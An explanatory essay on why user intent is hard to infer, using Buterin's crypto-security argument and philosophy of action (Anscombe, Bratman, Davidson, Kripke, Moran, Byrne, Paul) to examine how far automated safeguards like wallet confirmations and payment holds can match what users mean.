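# Why user intent is hard to infer, and how far that limits automated safeguards

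## What user intent is, and what a safeguard needs to know about it

User intent is what a person wants a computer system to do when they type a request, press a button or let a program act for them. Systems often do something else, and designers add safeguards to catch some of these cases. A safeguard is an automated check that allows, blocks or delays an action, or asks the user about it. For example, an email program asks about a missing attachment, a bank holds an unusual payment, and a coding assistant stops before it deletes a folder. To stop only unintended actions, a safeguard has to infer what the user meant. It can do so only from signals, which are anything a system can observe about a user, such as words, clicks, history or context.

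In a post on X on 22 February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued that no safeguard can perfectly match what a system does to what its user intends. In the opening lines, which ForkLog reproduces, he describes getting as close as possible to that match as the goal of both security and good user experience. Shibu explains in *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security* that security differs by focusing on rare and costly divergences, especially those that an adversary engineers. Buterin rules out perfect security because of the nature of intent, not because of bad code or careless programmers. According to U.Today's *Buterin Wants to Redefine Ethereum's Security* (2026), intent is "an extremely complex object that the user themselves does not have easy access to".

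That sentence combines two claims. The first is that whatever a user can type or click carries too little information to specify everything they want. The second is that users cannot readily tell what their own intent is. Either could be true without the other. A person might know exactly what they want but have no way to fit it into a form, or might have a simple wish and be mistaken about it. The difference matters for safeguard design because asking users more questions is a sensible response when their intent is too complex to express, but a doubtful one when they don't know it themselves.

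Buterin had argued for the complexity claim ten years earlier in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), days after an attacker drained the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract (a blockchain program that holds and moves money). The attacker had only used what the code allowed, so Buterin defined theft and loss as gaps between implementation and intent. If the fund had intended to allow the withdrawal, it would have been a donation. But that intent is hard to write down. A rule that nobody may remove 10,000 ETH from the fund needs an exception for payments the fund approved, perhaps in return for a valuable service. Someone may have manipulated the approval, so the exception needs its own condition, and so on.

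Progress in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, has since made it easier to tell faulty code from misunderstood intent. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Verification can apparently remove many coding faults, but a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. They write for a company that sells verification work, but their point holds regardless, because a proof checker tests whether a program meets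 its specification, not whether the specification matches what people wanted. Buterin had already wondered in 2016 whether a long enough list of fairness conditions might itself contain a bug.

### One coin for Bob

In Buterin's main example, a user makes a very simple request, to send 1 ETH (one unit of Ethereum's currency) to Bob. The system needs an address, a string of characters that corresponds to a cryptographic key, and whoever holds the private half of that key can spend what arrives. Bob himself, in the words quoted in Coin Edition's report *Vitalik Buterin Redefines Crypto Security as User Intent Alignment*, is "a complicated meatspace entity that cannot be easily mathematically defined". The address stands in for him, but there are several ways it can fail to do so.

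A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare shows how even careful people can end up with the wrong key. Alice and Bob both rely on an online directory of keys. A dishonest directory shows Alice her own true key and a false key for Bob, and shows Bob his own true key and a false key for Alice. Each of them looks up their own entry, finds it correct and trusts the rest, so Alice believes the false key is Bob's.

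Suppose a thief has copied the private key to Bob's address. The transaction that pays Bob and the one that pays the thief are then identical in every character. A safeguard that inspects only the transaction cannot tell them apart, however well designed it is. It would need another signal, such as news of the theft.

Even "ETH" can turn out to be ambiguous. In July 2016 much of the Ethereum community adopted a change to the ledger that reversed the DAO theft. Some miners, the operators whose computers then processed transactions, kept running the unchanged version, so there were now two ledgers with a shared history. People came to call their coins ETH and ETC, and anyone who had held a coin before the split now held one on each ledger. *Archy and Anarchic Chains* (2016), a commentary written the day after the split, argues that even whether the split had succeeded depends on which chain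 a person was on. Someone who had promised Bob a coin that June had not said which ledger they meant, and had probably never thought about it.

So the sender of 1 ETH takes a good deal for granted and states none of it:

- The person who gave out the address is the Bob whom the sender knows.
- The sender copied the address correctly.
- Bob still has the private key, and nobody else does.
- "ETH" refers to the coin on the ledger that both of them use.
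- The wallet (the program that manages the sender's keys) displays the same transaction that it sends.
- Bob is still owed the money.

EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent* mentions the copying error, the split network and the doubt about Bob's key. The other items are similar, and the list is incomplete. Okoth (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Explains How Crypto Can Protect Users*, describes the rest as common-sense knowledge that nobody can fully encode.

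Privacy is Buterin's harder case, since sending a coin at least has a definite result. Encryption hides what a message says but not who sent it to whom, or when. That leak is trivial for two friends arranging lunch, but it could be catastrophic for an employee writing to a journalist. The same instruction, "keep this private", sets a different standard in each case, and the standard isn't clear from the words alone.

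### Intention and user intent

Everyday speech uses "intention" and "intent" interchangeably. The question of what a safeguard must know becomes clearer with the two apart.

An intention is a person's commitment to doing something, now or later. The definition has to cover both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the philosopher Donald Davidson at first treated the intention with which someone acts as a way of redescribing the action in terms of its reason. This account had trouble with plans for the future, where there is no action yet to describe. Commitment also distinguishes intention from admiration and desire. A person can admire a plan to visit the zoo tomorrow, or want very much to go, without having decided to go. Desires compete to influence what a person does, while an intention settles the matter, at least until the person reconsiders.

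User intent is the condition that a user's intention or desire places on what a system should bring about. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) bases this definition on the philosophical idea of conditions of satisfaction, meaning what would have to be true for a desire to be fulfilled or an intention carried out. Unlike an intention, which concerns the person's own action, user intent concerns an outcome that something else should produce. Someone who asks an assistant to book a table intends to have it booked, and the user intent is that a table be booked. User intent also differs from intention in that it can come from a desire alone. A user who types "I'd love to be rid of all these old photos" has expressed a condition, an album without old photos, but may not have decided anything.

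An assistant that deleted the photos would satisfy the intent as stated but do something the user had not decided to do. Before an irreversible action, a safeguard therefore needs information on both the outcome the user wants and how firmly they have decided on it. Ram and colleagues make the same distinction for system design, where a system may weigh a desire against other considerations or set it aside, but the user expects it to carry out an intention.

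### What a request leaves open

Every request leaves some details unstated, and those details are of different kinds. For example, a user might tell an assistant, "Book a table for dinner with my parents on Friday."

The restaurant has four free tables, and the user does not mind which one they get, so their intent is underconstrained on this detail. Dinner must start by seven because the user's mother has to catch a train at ten, but the user forgot to mention it. Their intent about the time is underexpressed, because they have a definite answer in mind but have not conveyed it. The restaurant also wants a deposit for each guest, which the user has never thought about. If the assistant asked, they would agree to £5 and refuse £20. Their intent about the deposit is indeterminate, because they have not settled the detail but would accept some options and reject others.

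The terms "underconstrained", "underexpressed" and "indeterminate" come from Ram and colleagues, who used them to classify the systems in a review of 198 papers. One way to make them exact is to treat an intent as the set of all outcomes the user would accept. A detail is underconstrained if the user would accept the outcome however the assistant settles it. It is underexpressed if the user would accept only some choices and knows which ones, but hasn't conveyed this in the request. It is indeterminate if the user hasn't yet decided which choices are acceptable, and does so only on seeing the options.

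Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. People commit to an end and fill in the means as they go, which is usually sensible, so open details are not a sign that a user is confused. The payment to Bob has open details of every kind. Which of the network's computers processes it is underconstrained, which Bob the sender means is underexpressed, and which ledger they meant, for a sender surprised by the 2016 split, was indeterminate.

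An automated system cannot distinguish the three kinds of gap from the request alone, which mentions no table, no time and no deposit. Asking about the table would waste the user's time. Asking about the time would recover an answer the user already has, though a good guess from their calendar might recover it too. The user has no answer yet about the deposit, so asking prompts them to form a view, which may depend on the options the assistant offers. Better inference therefore helps with underexpressed intent but cannot, by itself, complete indeterminate intent.

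### Recognising, articulating and verifying

Three tasks have to go well for a system to do what a user meant and for the user to be sure that it did. The user has to articulate the intent in words or another form the system accepts. The system has to recognise the intent from that expression and any other signals it has. The user then has to verify that the action or outcome matches what they meant. Each task can fail while the others succeed.

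Suppose the sender says "pay Bob, my landlord" and the wallet selects a different Bob from the contact list. The sender expressed the intent well enough, but the wallet failed to recognize it. If the wallet shows a full name and photograph before it sends anything, the sender can still notice the error and cancel.

Users sometimes can't articulate their intent. Ram and colleagues take an example from Gensors, a system that lets people describe events for a sensor to watch for. A parent may know exactly what counts as their toddler "getting into mischief" and be unable to state the criteria, yet could sort ten pictures without hesitation. This knowledge is tacit, and a user who has it can often verify a result that they could not have specified.

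In the case of the dishonest directory, by contrast, Alice says clearly whom she wants to pay, and her wallet interprets her request correctly. But she can only check whether a string of characters matches the directory's entry for Bob. It does, and the money goes to someone else. Interpreting her request better would not have prevented this.

Safeguards differ in which of these tasks they depend on. A confirmation screen depends on verification, a form with a spending limit on articulation, and a model that judges whether a payment looks normal on recognition. Buterin proposes that users express their intent in several overlapping ways and that the system act only when these agree. This helps most when the checks do not all fail for the same reason.

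### False blocks and misses

A safeguard's job is easier than an assistant's in one respect, because it only has to judge whether a proposed action is acceptable, while the assistant has to find an outcome that the user would accept. A bank can hold a transfer of someone's entire savings to a new account without knowing how that person wants to spend the money. The bank may still be wrong to hold it, because the customer could be buying a house.

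A safeguard can be wrong in two ways. A false block occurs when it stops an action the user intended, and a miss occurs when it allows one the user did not intend. A safeguard could avoid all misses by stopping every action, or all false blocks by stopping none, but keeping both low is hard. When unintended actions are rare, even a low rate of false blocks can mean that most of the actions stopped were intended. In a hypothetical million transfers, 1,000 are unintended. A safeguard that stops 95 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the intended transfers would catch 950 unintended transfers and miss 50. It would also stop 9,990 intended transfers, more than ten for every unintended one it catches.

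If Buterin's argument is sound, these errors can never both fall to zero. The argument gives no estimate of how large they must be, and a safeguard that makes a few errors may still be worth having. Counting the errors is also complicated, because both definitions depend on there being a fact about what the user intended. When the intent is indeterminate, as with the £20 deposit, there is no such fact at the moment of the action, and whether the safeguard made an error may depend on what the user decides when asked later.

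How much of the problem would remain after better engineering depends largely on the claim about access, and the Bob example does little to support that claim. The sender knows who Bob is but cannot get Bob into the address field, which is a problem of complexity. Only the split ledger comes close to a case in which the sender looks for their own intent and finds nothing definite. The access claim needs separate evidence, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about it. Many philosophers hold that people ordinarily know what they intend without observing themselves or weighing evidence, while psychologists have recorded people sincerely explaining choices they never made. These positions may conflict less than they seem to, since a person can know that they are paying Bob and be wrong about why.

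## Philosophical arguments about what a person intends when they act

Much of what a safeguard can observe is behaviour, such as a user pressing a button, pasting an address or moving a file. Philosophers of action have long argued about how far behaviour settles what a person intends. Their examples involve water pumps, shopping and arithmetic, but most apply to clicks with little change.

### One action under many descriptions

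A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a lot of sawdust. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, uses this example to show that people can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. The man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, which is intentional under only some descriptions.

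Anscombe's best-known case, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. As he pumps, his muscles contract, his arm goes up and down and casts a shadow on a rockery that looks like a face, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. He is also refilling the house's water supply. Somebody has poisoned the source, so he is poisoning the people inside, party chiefs carrying out a genocide.

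Anscombe sorts these descriptions by asking "Why are you doing that?" about each. If the man answers that he didn't know he was tapping out a rhythm, he was not doing it intentionally. If he gives a reason, he was acting intentionally, and the reason is often another description of the same action. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to refill the supply and, if he is in on the plot, refills the supply to poison the inhabitants. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with the same blow.

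An action can also be described by its consequences. In an example of Donald Davidson's that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and also alerts a burglar. In software, one click can have many consequences. A user who clicks "Approve" in a crypto wallet may be closing a pop-up, logging in to a game and giving the game's contract permission to withdraw all their tokens, all of which the wallet records as one event. The user certainly meant to close the pop-up, but the click is weak evidence that they knew about the permission, which can cost them money. So a designer who wants a safeguard to check whether the user "intended the action" first has to choose which description of the action to use.

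The best reply is that other people's intentions are usually obvious. Anscombe herself thought so. She observed that if we list what someone is doing, we mostly list things they are doing intentionally, and we rarely need to check (Speaks, 2009, *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*). The essay *What have I done?* takes this further. When a man crosses the road to a bar, licking his lips and feeling for his wallet, we see that he means to get a beer, much as we see the time on a clock. He could be an actor or an undercover detective, but such cases don't rule out genuine ones, any more than forged banknotes rule out real ones. The essay also covers people who make the same movements with opposite intentions, as when one man runs at a woman to attack her and another runs at her to pull her clear. Even then, the men's histories and circumstances usually show which is which.

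This seems right about people watching people, but it is less reassuring about a wallet program, which can't detect the lips or the bar, though more signals would help. The reply also depends on nobody having arranged the scene to mislead. A thief who builds a fake login page wants the user to describe the click as logging in while the contract carries out a different action.

### Effects that a person foresees but does not intend

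Suppose instead that the pumper has no part in the plot. Someone pays him to pump, he learns that the water is poisoned, and he carries on. If we ask why he is poisoning the household, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that he does not poison them intentionally, because this answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone. She calls such effects voluntary, because the person knew about them and could have prevented them by giving up the action (quoted in Cavanaugh, 2015, *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*).

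By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the same man as poisoning the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants their deaths. Ordinary usage does not settle whether the poisoning is intentional, since experiments suggest that people call a side effect intentional more readily when it is bad. But on both accounts, he does not intend the poisoning.

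If the encyclopedia is right, the case refutes what Michael Bratman calls the Simple View, that a person does A intentionally only if they intend to do A. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, attacks that view with a different example. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game the player steers a missile towards a target, and both games are hard. The machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets: if both are about to be hit, the machines shut down. There is a reward for hitting either one. The player knows all this, tries for both, and hits target 1 by skill. Bratman then argues as follows:

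1. The player hit target 1 intentionally, having wanted to hit it, tried to, and succeeded in the way they were trying to.
2. On the Simple View, the player therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. The player was trying just as hard, in the same way, to hit target 2, and so intended to hit that as well.
4. The player knew that hitting both was impossible. It is irrational to hold intentions that cannot all succeed if one's beliefs are true, because intentions are there to be combined into a workable plan.
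5. But it was perfectly reasonable to try for both targets, so the Simple View is false.

Bratman concludes that the player intended something, perhaps to try for each target, without intending to hit either in particular.

A critic might answer that the player intentionally hit only "one of the two targets", which they did intend. Bratman replies that each target guided its own attempt, and that the player stopped on seeing that target 1 had been hit. A critic could also keep the Simple View and treat consistency as a presumption that a good enough reason can override. Bratman sees no such reason here, because the player can pursue the reward just as well by intending only to try. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hugh McCann objects that Bratman's account multiplies intention-like states, with one attitude for what the player intends and another for what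 they are merely aiming at.

In an everyday version of the case, a fan might queue on two ticket sites for the same concert, knowing that the venue will honour only one purchase. A safeguard that treated incompatible orders as a sign of error would wrongly block the fan.

Side effects are much more common than linked games. Bratman describes a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down their sneakers. The runner does not intend this, and one sign is that they aren't looking for ways to wear the sneakers down, whereas someone who intends to reach the track by nine will work out how to get there. Van Miltenburg (2012), in *Practical Knowledge and Foreseen Side Effects*, suggests a similar test for two gardeners who pump poisoned water into a house. One wants to kill the inhabitants and the other only wants his pay. They make the same movements and know the same facts. If they learned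 that the water was clean, the first would look for another way to poison the household and the second would not care. A film of the pumping would not show this difference, because it lies in what they would do in a situation that hasn't arisen.

Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, defends the Simple View by proposing that people intend one thing rather than another, instead of intending things outright. In his example, a billionaire offers Ben $3 million to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben finds out that a family is inside and reluctantly keeps pumping. He intends to kill them rather than stop, but not rather than let them live, because he would gladly take the money without the deaths. Peet can then say that Ben killed the family intentionally and intended to do so relative to one alternative, while explaining why "Ben intended to kill the family" sounds false.

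Whether or not this theory of intention is right, it is useful for thinking about software. A user who pays a £4 fee to send money tonight intends to pay it rather than wait until Monday, but not rather than send the money tonight for free. If a free option exists, the system can offer it to find out whether the user prefers it. But a safeguard should not block every effect the user did not aim at, since nearly every action has side effects that people know about and accept. Knowing whether the user was aware of a side effect and accepts it is more useful than knowing whether they aimed at it.

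### Plans that leave the means open

In January a woman decides to go to her sister's wedding in Lisbon in June. She turns down a work trip for that week and tells her sister to count on her. She has not chosen a flight. Even an assistant that had read all her emails could not find out which flight she intends to take, because she doesn't yet intend to take any particular one.

Her plan is partial, and Bratman argued in his 1987 book that plans typically are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks committing early helps people because they can decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think or will think badly. They can also carry out long projects and let others rely on them. None of these benefits requires a complete plan, and waiting for one would often mean losing them.

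An incomplete plan still limits what a person can rationally choose next. On Bratman's account, rational intentions should be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs. Someone who intends an end, and believes that a certain means is necessary to it, should also intend the means or give up the end. If the woman can only get there by air, she is under pressure to choose a flight before June, and it has to land before the ceremony. An assistant could use this to rule out hundreds of flights, but her plan doesn't determine which of the few remaining flights to book.

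Some details stay out of a plan even while the person carries it out. In Bratman's example, a skilled basketball player taking a jump shot knows that the shot involves stopping on the left foot but need not intend to stop on it, because plans are usually only as detailed as a person's skills require. Similarly, someone who drags a folder to another disk need not have any intention about the order in which the files copy, and will probably never form one.

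Critics of Bratman have mostly disputed his rules of consistency and coherence, which some regard as a myth. They have paid less attention to his claim that plans are partial. Someone could resist that claim's consequences for software by arguing that a person's wider preferences may determine a detail missing from their plan. The wedding guest hates early starts, always chooses an aisle seat and would never pay £900. An assistant that knew this could predict her choice before she made it, and she might be delighted with the result.

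This reply works for many details and makes the practical problem smaller. But the assistant would be predicting a decision she has not made, and sometimes her preferences will not settle it either. Philosophers call two options "on a par" when neither is better but they are too different to count as equally good. A cheap flight with a night in Madrid and an expensive direct flight might be on a par. Taking £10 off one would settle the choice if they were equally good, but it need not if they are on a par, and she may still care a great deal about choosing for herself. Her intent is then indeterminate, and an assistant that books one of the flights has made the decision for her.

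### Actions that misfire

Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they serve different purposes. If the shopping list includes butter and the man picks up margarine by mistake, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list, which should be changed to "margarine".

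She uses the example to introduce the knowledge people have of their own actions without observing them, but it applies just as well to records of behaviour. Suppose a user means to archive a message but hits the next button, "Delete", and the system logs a deletion. Like the detective's list, the log is accurate about what happened, but the user would not accept it as a statement of what they meant to do. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, defines a slip as an error of performance in which the agent violates their own governing intention. A program that learns what users want from their clicks, and treats every click as a choice, will count slips as preferences.

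Omissions can also be unintended. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on a bicycle. If he rides straight past, a record of his route does not show whether he forgot to stop or changed his mind.

Anscombe places the mistake in the performance only if it does not come from a false belief about the means. Suppose that a user clicks "Remove", believing that this takes a photo off their phone but leaves the copy in their online account, when in fact it deletes both. They clicked the button they meant to click, so the mistake is in their belief about what it does. Letting through either this click or the earlier slip counts as a miss, but the two mistakes need different remedies. The question "Delete this message?" would probably catch the slip, because the user was expecting the word "archive". The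 second user would say yes to "Remove this photo?", so they need to be told that removing it also deletes the online copy.

A sender who mistypes Bob's address when paying him has made a slip, while one who trusts a dishonest directory for the address has a false belief about how to pay him.

One objection is that the shopping list can be wrong too. The man may have seen that margarine was half price and changed his mind, in which case the basket reflects his intention and the list is out of date. People also write lists that they have no real prospect of following. In *What have I done?*, a man on his way to the bar tells himself that he will only look in and ask whether Jeff has been there. He has said this every evening for 25 years and has always stayed until closing time. A record of what he does, like the detective's, is a better guide to his intention than what he tells himself. The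 essay concludes that even the most explicit statement of an intention is not sufficient evidence of it.

So behaviour is still useful evidence under Anscombe's argument. A long record of behaviour can correct a single statement of intent, and a click followed at once by "Undo" is a strong sign of a slip. But a record can't replace the list, because it contains the errors that the list is supposed to expose. A program that predicts users' next clicks can ignore this problem if slips are rare, but a safeguard can't, because its purpose is to catch rare errors.

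### Rules that fit the same record

The American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, and Kripke picks a low one for convenience. The person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5. By "plus", says the sceptic, this person has always meant a different function, called quus:

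- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. For example, both rules give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. Raising the threshold from 57 to 58, 59 and so on gives endlessly many more rules that fit the same past answers. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition.

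Kripke rejects several answers. One is that the person learned a general method, such as combining two heaps of marbles and counting the result. The sceptic can then ask what they meant by "count", which might have been a procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps contains 57 or more. Another is that they were disposed all along to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and a disposition determines only what they would say, not what they would be right to say. This is close to Anscombe's point about the two lists, since a description of someone's performance, even their possible performance, does not supply the standard for judging it. The simplicity of addition does not help either. It may be a reason to prefer one hypothesis to another, but the sceptic is asking what fact the hypotheses are about.

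The best-known replies appeal to shared practice. In the reply Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about a person in isolation establishes that they mean addition, but other people are entitled to say so when that person's answers agree with theirs often enough. John McDowell and others think the problem comes from assuming that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and is shown in what people call following the rule and going against it. On both views, "plus" belongs to a practice in which people teach sums, check them and correct one another. A teacher would correct a child who answered 5, and a shopkeeper adding up a bill has no reason to consider quus.

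In ordinary life this rules out quus, but it is less effective against rival rules that are sensible. Suppose a business owner has approved 30 invoices from the same supplier, all for less than £500, and an automated assistant must now decide whether to pay one for £9,000. The approvals fit the rule "pay this supplier", but they also fit "pay this supplier's small invoices" and "pay this supplier until the kitchen is finished". Real owners follow all three rules. Shared practice narrows the options, and so does context. For example, a £9,000 invoice for a new oven is less surprising if the owner ordered an oven last week. Without either, 30 more small invoices would not help the assistant decide which rule the owner is following.

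Researchers have proved related results in formal work on inferring goals from behaviour. They usually assume that there is a fact about what the true goal is, but that the data fail to single it out, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any such fact.

### Hidden intentions and unfinished ones

The arguments about descriptions, side effects and misfires show that intent is hard to know from outside, since in each case the person has a definite intention that their behaviour doesn't reveal. The pumper knows whether he is in on the plot, and the shopper knows that he wanted butter. An observer with more signals would judge intent better, and could often ask the person.

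Partial plans show that intent is sometimes incomplete. In January the wedding guest could answer every question honestly and still not name a flight. The business owner may have had a limit of £500 in mind and never mentioned it, in which case the assistant doesn't know the limit. But if the owner had never imagined an invoice for £9,000, there may be no limit to discover. Kripke's sceptic would conclude that even "plus" has no settled meaning, which Kripke himself found intolerable. The difficulty for safeguards remains even if the sceptic is wrong, because a record of behaviour is consistent with several sensible rules.

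These arguments give little support to Buterin's claim that users lack ready access to their own intent. Most of the hidden intentions they describe are hidden only from observers, and when a plan is unfinished, the user has not yet formed the missing intention. A better example of what Buterin has in mind is a man who tells himself every evening that he is only going to look in at the bar, and then stays.

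## Philosophical accounts of how people know their own intentions

Someone filling a kettle can usually say that they are making tea without watching their own hands to find out. Philosophers call this first-person authority. People can report certain things about themselves without giving evidence, and others ordinarily believe them. If this authority covered everything the designers of a safeguard need to know, they could deal with hidden intentions by asking users. Whether it does depends partly on how people know what they intend, which philosophers dispute.

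### Knowing what one is doing without observation

Anscombe held that people know their own intentional actions without observation, much as they know some of their own bodily movements. *Perception and Practical Knowledge* (Schwenkler, 2011) quotes her example of opening a window. Someone who hears the noise asks what she is doing, and she answers "Opening the window" without first working out what her movements are causing. The window also throws a spot of light on the wall, but she is not casting the light intentionally. When somebody asks about the light, she has to notice it, or reason about the sun, before she can say that she is producing it.

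Having to find out that one has done something is therefore a sign that one did not mean to do it. A pedestrian who says "I only noticed afterwards that I had set off the traffic lights" implies that they weren't trying to. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe's "Why?" question also does not apply in such cases.

Anscombe accepted that people use their eyes when they act. Someone painting a wall yellow looks at the wall, and she compares this to the role of the eyes in writing. Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* quotes her as calling observation "merely an aid" in writing. A person can write their name in the dark, though less neatly, and still know what they are writing.

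Schwenkler finds this harder to accept in the case of someone painting a wall yellow. A painter who has picked up white paint by mistake is not painting the wall yellow, even if they believe they are, and sometimes they can find this out only by looking. Anscombe refuses to avoid the problem by saying that people intentionally do whatever they think they are doing, which she calls a "false avenue of escape". In her view, an intentional action is a public event, and the painter's knowledge is about what is happening to the wall. Likewise, a user can know that they are "paying Bob" only if the money is going to Bob.

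### Ten carbon copies

Davidson argued by counterexample that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. A man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet and has no confidence that it is. If it is, Davidson argued, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. In another of Davidson's cases, also discussed in Stathopoulos's *Knowing Achievements*, a man writes a will to provide for his children and doubts until his death that it will work.

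Some philosophers reply that the copier intends only to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, because if he presses hard and gets four copies, he has certainly tried, but it would be odd to say he has done what he intended.

Others point to the tense of the verb. A person who puts the kettle on is making tea even if the phone rings and they never finish. Similarly, the copier may know that he is making ten copies without knowing that they will all come out first time. But Kevin Falvey, whom Schwenkler quotes, observes that someone whose stove turns out to be broken was never making tea, only trying to. If the stack of paper is too thick for any pen, the copier is also only trying to make ten copies, and he has no way to tell this from the top sheet.

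A third group deny that he makes the copies intentionally, because his success is too much like winning a lottery. Shepherd and Carter (2022) answer this objection in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* by replacing the copier with an expert. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official attempts, when the league average was about 26 per cent. His hits were due to years of practice rather than luck, so it seems right that he got many of them intentionally. Yet he failed nearly two times in three, and could hardly have known in mid-swing that he was getting a hit. The same point applies to everyday actions. Beth cracks eggs with the intention of keeping yolk off the counter, and she often fails. When she succeeds, she does so intentionally, even though she did not know that she would.

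Shepherd and Carter's explanation is that intentional action is compatible with more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is. This seems to defeat Anscombe's claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing. In a later book, which Shepherd and Carter quote, Schwenkler concedes that the claim does not hold in every case, though he thinks the exceptions are unusual.

Much of her view still holds. Pujols knows that he is swinging, and Davidson himself accepted that people know what they are doing under some description. A user who presses "Send" knows that they are pressing it, and probably that they are trying to reach a colleague. But they may be unsure whether the message is going to the right colleague, just as the man with the pen is unsure whether he is making the tenth copy.

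### Settling what to do

Anscombe's claim also raises a question about evidence. If deciding to go to a party includes believing that one will go, people who decide to go seem to form that belief before they have any grounds for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. P. Grice complained that this makes a decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". One answer is that the decision is itself evidence, because people who decide to go to parties mostly go. Critics compare this to someone who becomes convinced that they can leap a chasm, knowing that being convinced will enable them to do it.

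Philosophers use transparency accounts to try to explain how people could know their own minds without gathering evidence about themselves or looking inward. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider armies and alliances, not your own beliefs. Once you reach a conclusion about whether there will be a war, you also know what you think.

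Richard Moran developed the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He argues that, in the most important cases, people know their attitudes by making up their minds. A woman who wonders whether she intends to go to her sister's wedding can consider whether to go, and her decision answers both questions. She speaks with authority because the matter is up to her, not because she has a better view of some inner fact. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018), Gertler describes the complaint behind such views as the worry that people would be spectators of their own minds if they learned of their intentions from evidence. Gertler defends the evidence-based approach, arguing that it can allow for the fact that people intend things for reasons.

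Alex Byrne thinks Moran generalised from too few examples. In his contribution to Byrne and Boyle (2011), *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, he points out that people's minds are often made up already. Someone can know that they believe Obama was born in Hawaii just by recalling that he was, with no deliberation. Byrne proposes that people move from a fact to a belief about themselves:

- Obama was born in Hawaii.
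- So I believe that Obama was born in Hawaii.

When a person infers from a premise that they believe it, the conclusion is true, because people can only reason from premises they accept. The inference still looks like bad reasoning, since there are many facts that any given person does not believe.

For intentions, Byrne considers starting from "Going to the party is the best option" and rejects it. Someone mixing a drink may intend to pour the vodka before the orange juice while thinking that either order would do. He suggests this instead:

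- I will go to the party.
- So I intend to go to the party.

The inference from "I will do this" to "I intend to do this" has obvious exceptions. A student who has skipped the lectures may think "I will fail this exam" without intending to fail, and Bratman's marathon runner expects to wear down their sneakers without intending to. Byrne's solution is that people don't make the inference when they think good evidence supports their belief about what they will do. The student expects to fail because of the missed lectures, but a student who had decided to fail as a protest would need no such evidence. The inference also works only for oneself. If I see that André is about to step on an ant, I can't conclude that he intends to.

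Paul (2015) argues in *The Transparency of Intention* that neither version works for intention. A person's reasons often leave a choice open, or favor something other than what the person intends. A smoker may conclude that they ought to quit but knowingly intend to keep smoking, so settling what they ought to do will not tell them what they intend.

A seminar handout on MIT OpenCourseWare lists Paul's objections to Byrne. People tend to say "I intend to" precisely when they would not say "I will", as in "I intend to get petrol on the way home, although I might forget." An anxious person may be convinced, without any evidence, that they are about to trip, yet not intend to trip. Paul also argues that Byrne's treatment of side effects is circular. The runner's evidence that the sneakers will wear out includes the intention to run the race. To classify the wear as a side effect, the runner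 must already know that they intend to run and do not intend the wear, which is what they were supposed to learn by using the method.

Byrne could perhaps handle the petrol example by letting people start from "I will get petrol unless I forget". The circularity objection is harder to answer, because a theory of how people know their intentions mainly needs to explain how they tell their aims from side effects.

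### Decisions as evidence

Paul instead separates decisions from intentions. A decision is an event at a particular time, while an intention is a lasting disposition to plan and act in certain ways. When a traveller thinks "Right, I'll take the Tuesday flight", the thought is itself her decision, rather than a report of one she made a moment earlier. Paul compares it to a promise, which a person makes by saying the words. The traveller can then conclude that she intends to take the flight, because deciding is the normal way to form an intention.

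This account handles the cases that cause trouble for transparency. The driver has decided to get petrol but may still forget. The smoker has decided to keep smoking despite the reasons against it. The runner decided to run but never decided to wear out the sneakers, and the anxious walker never decided to trip.

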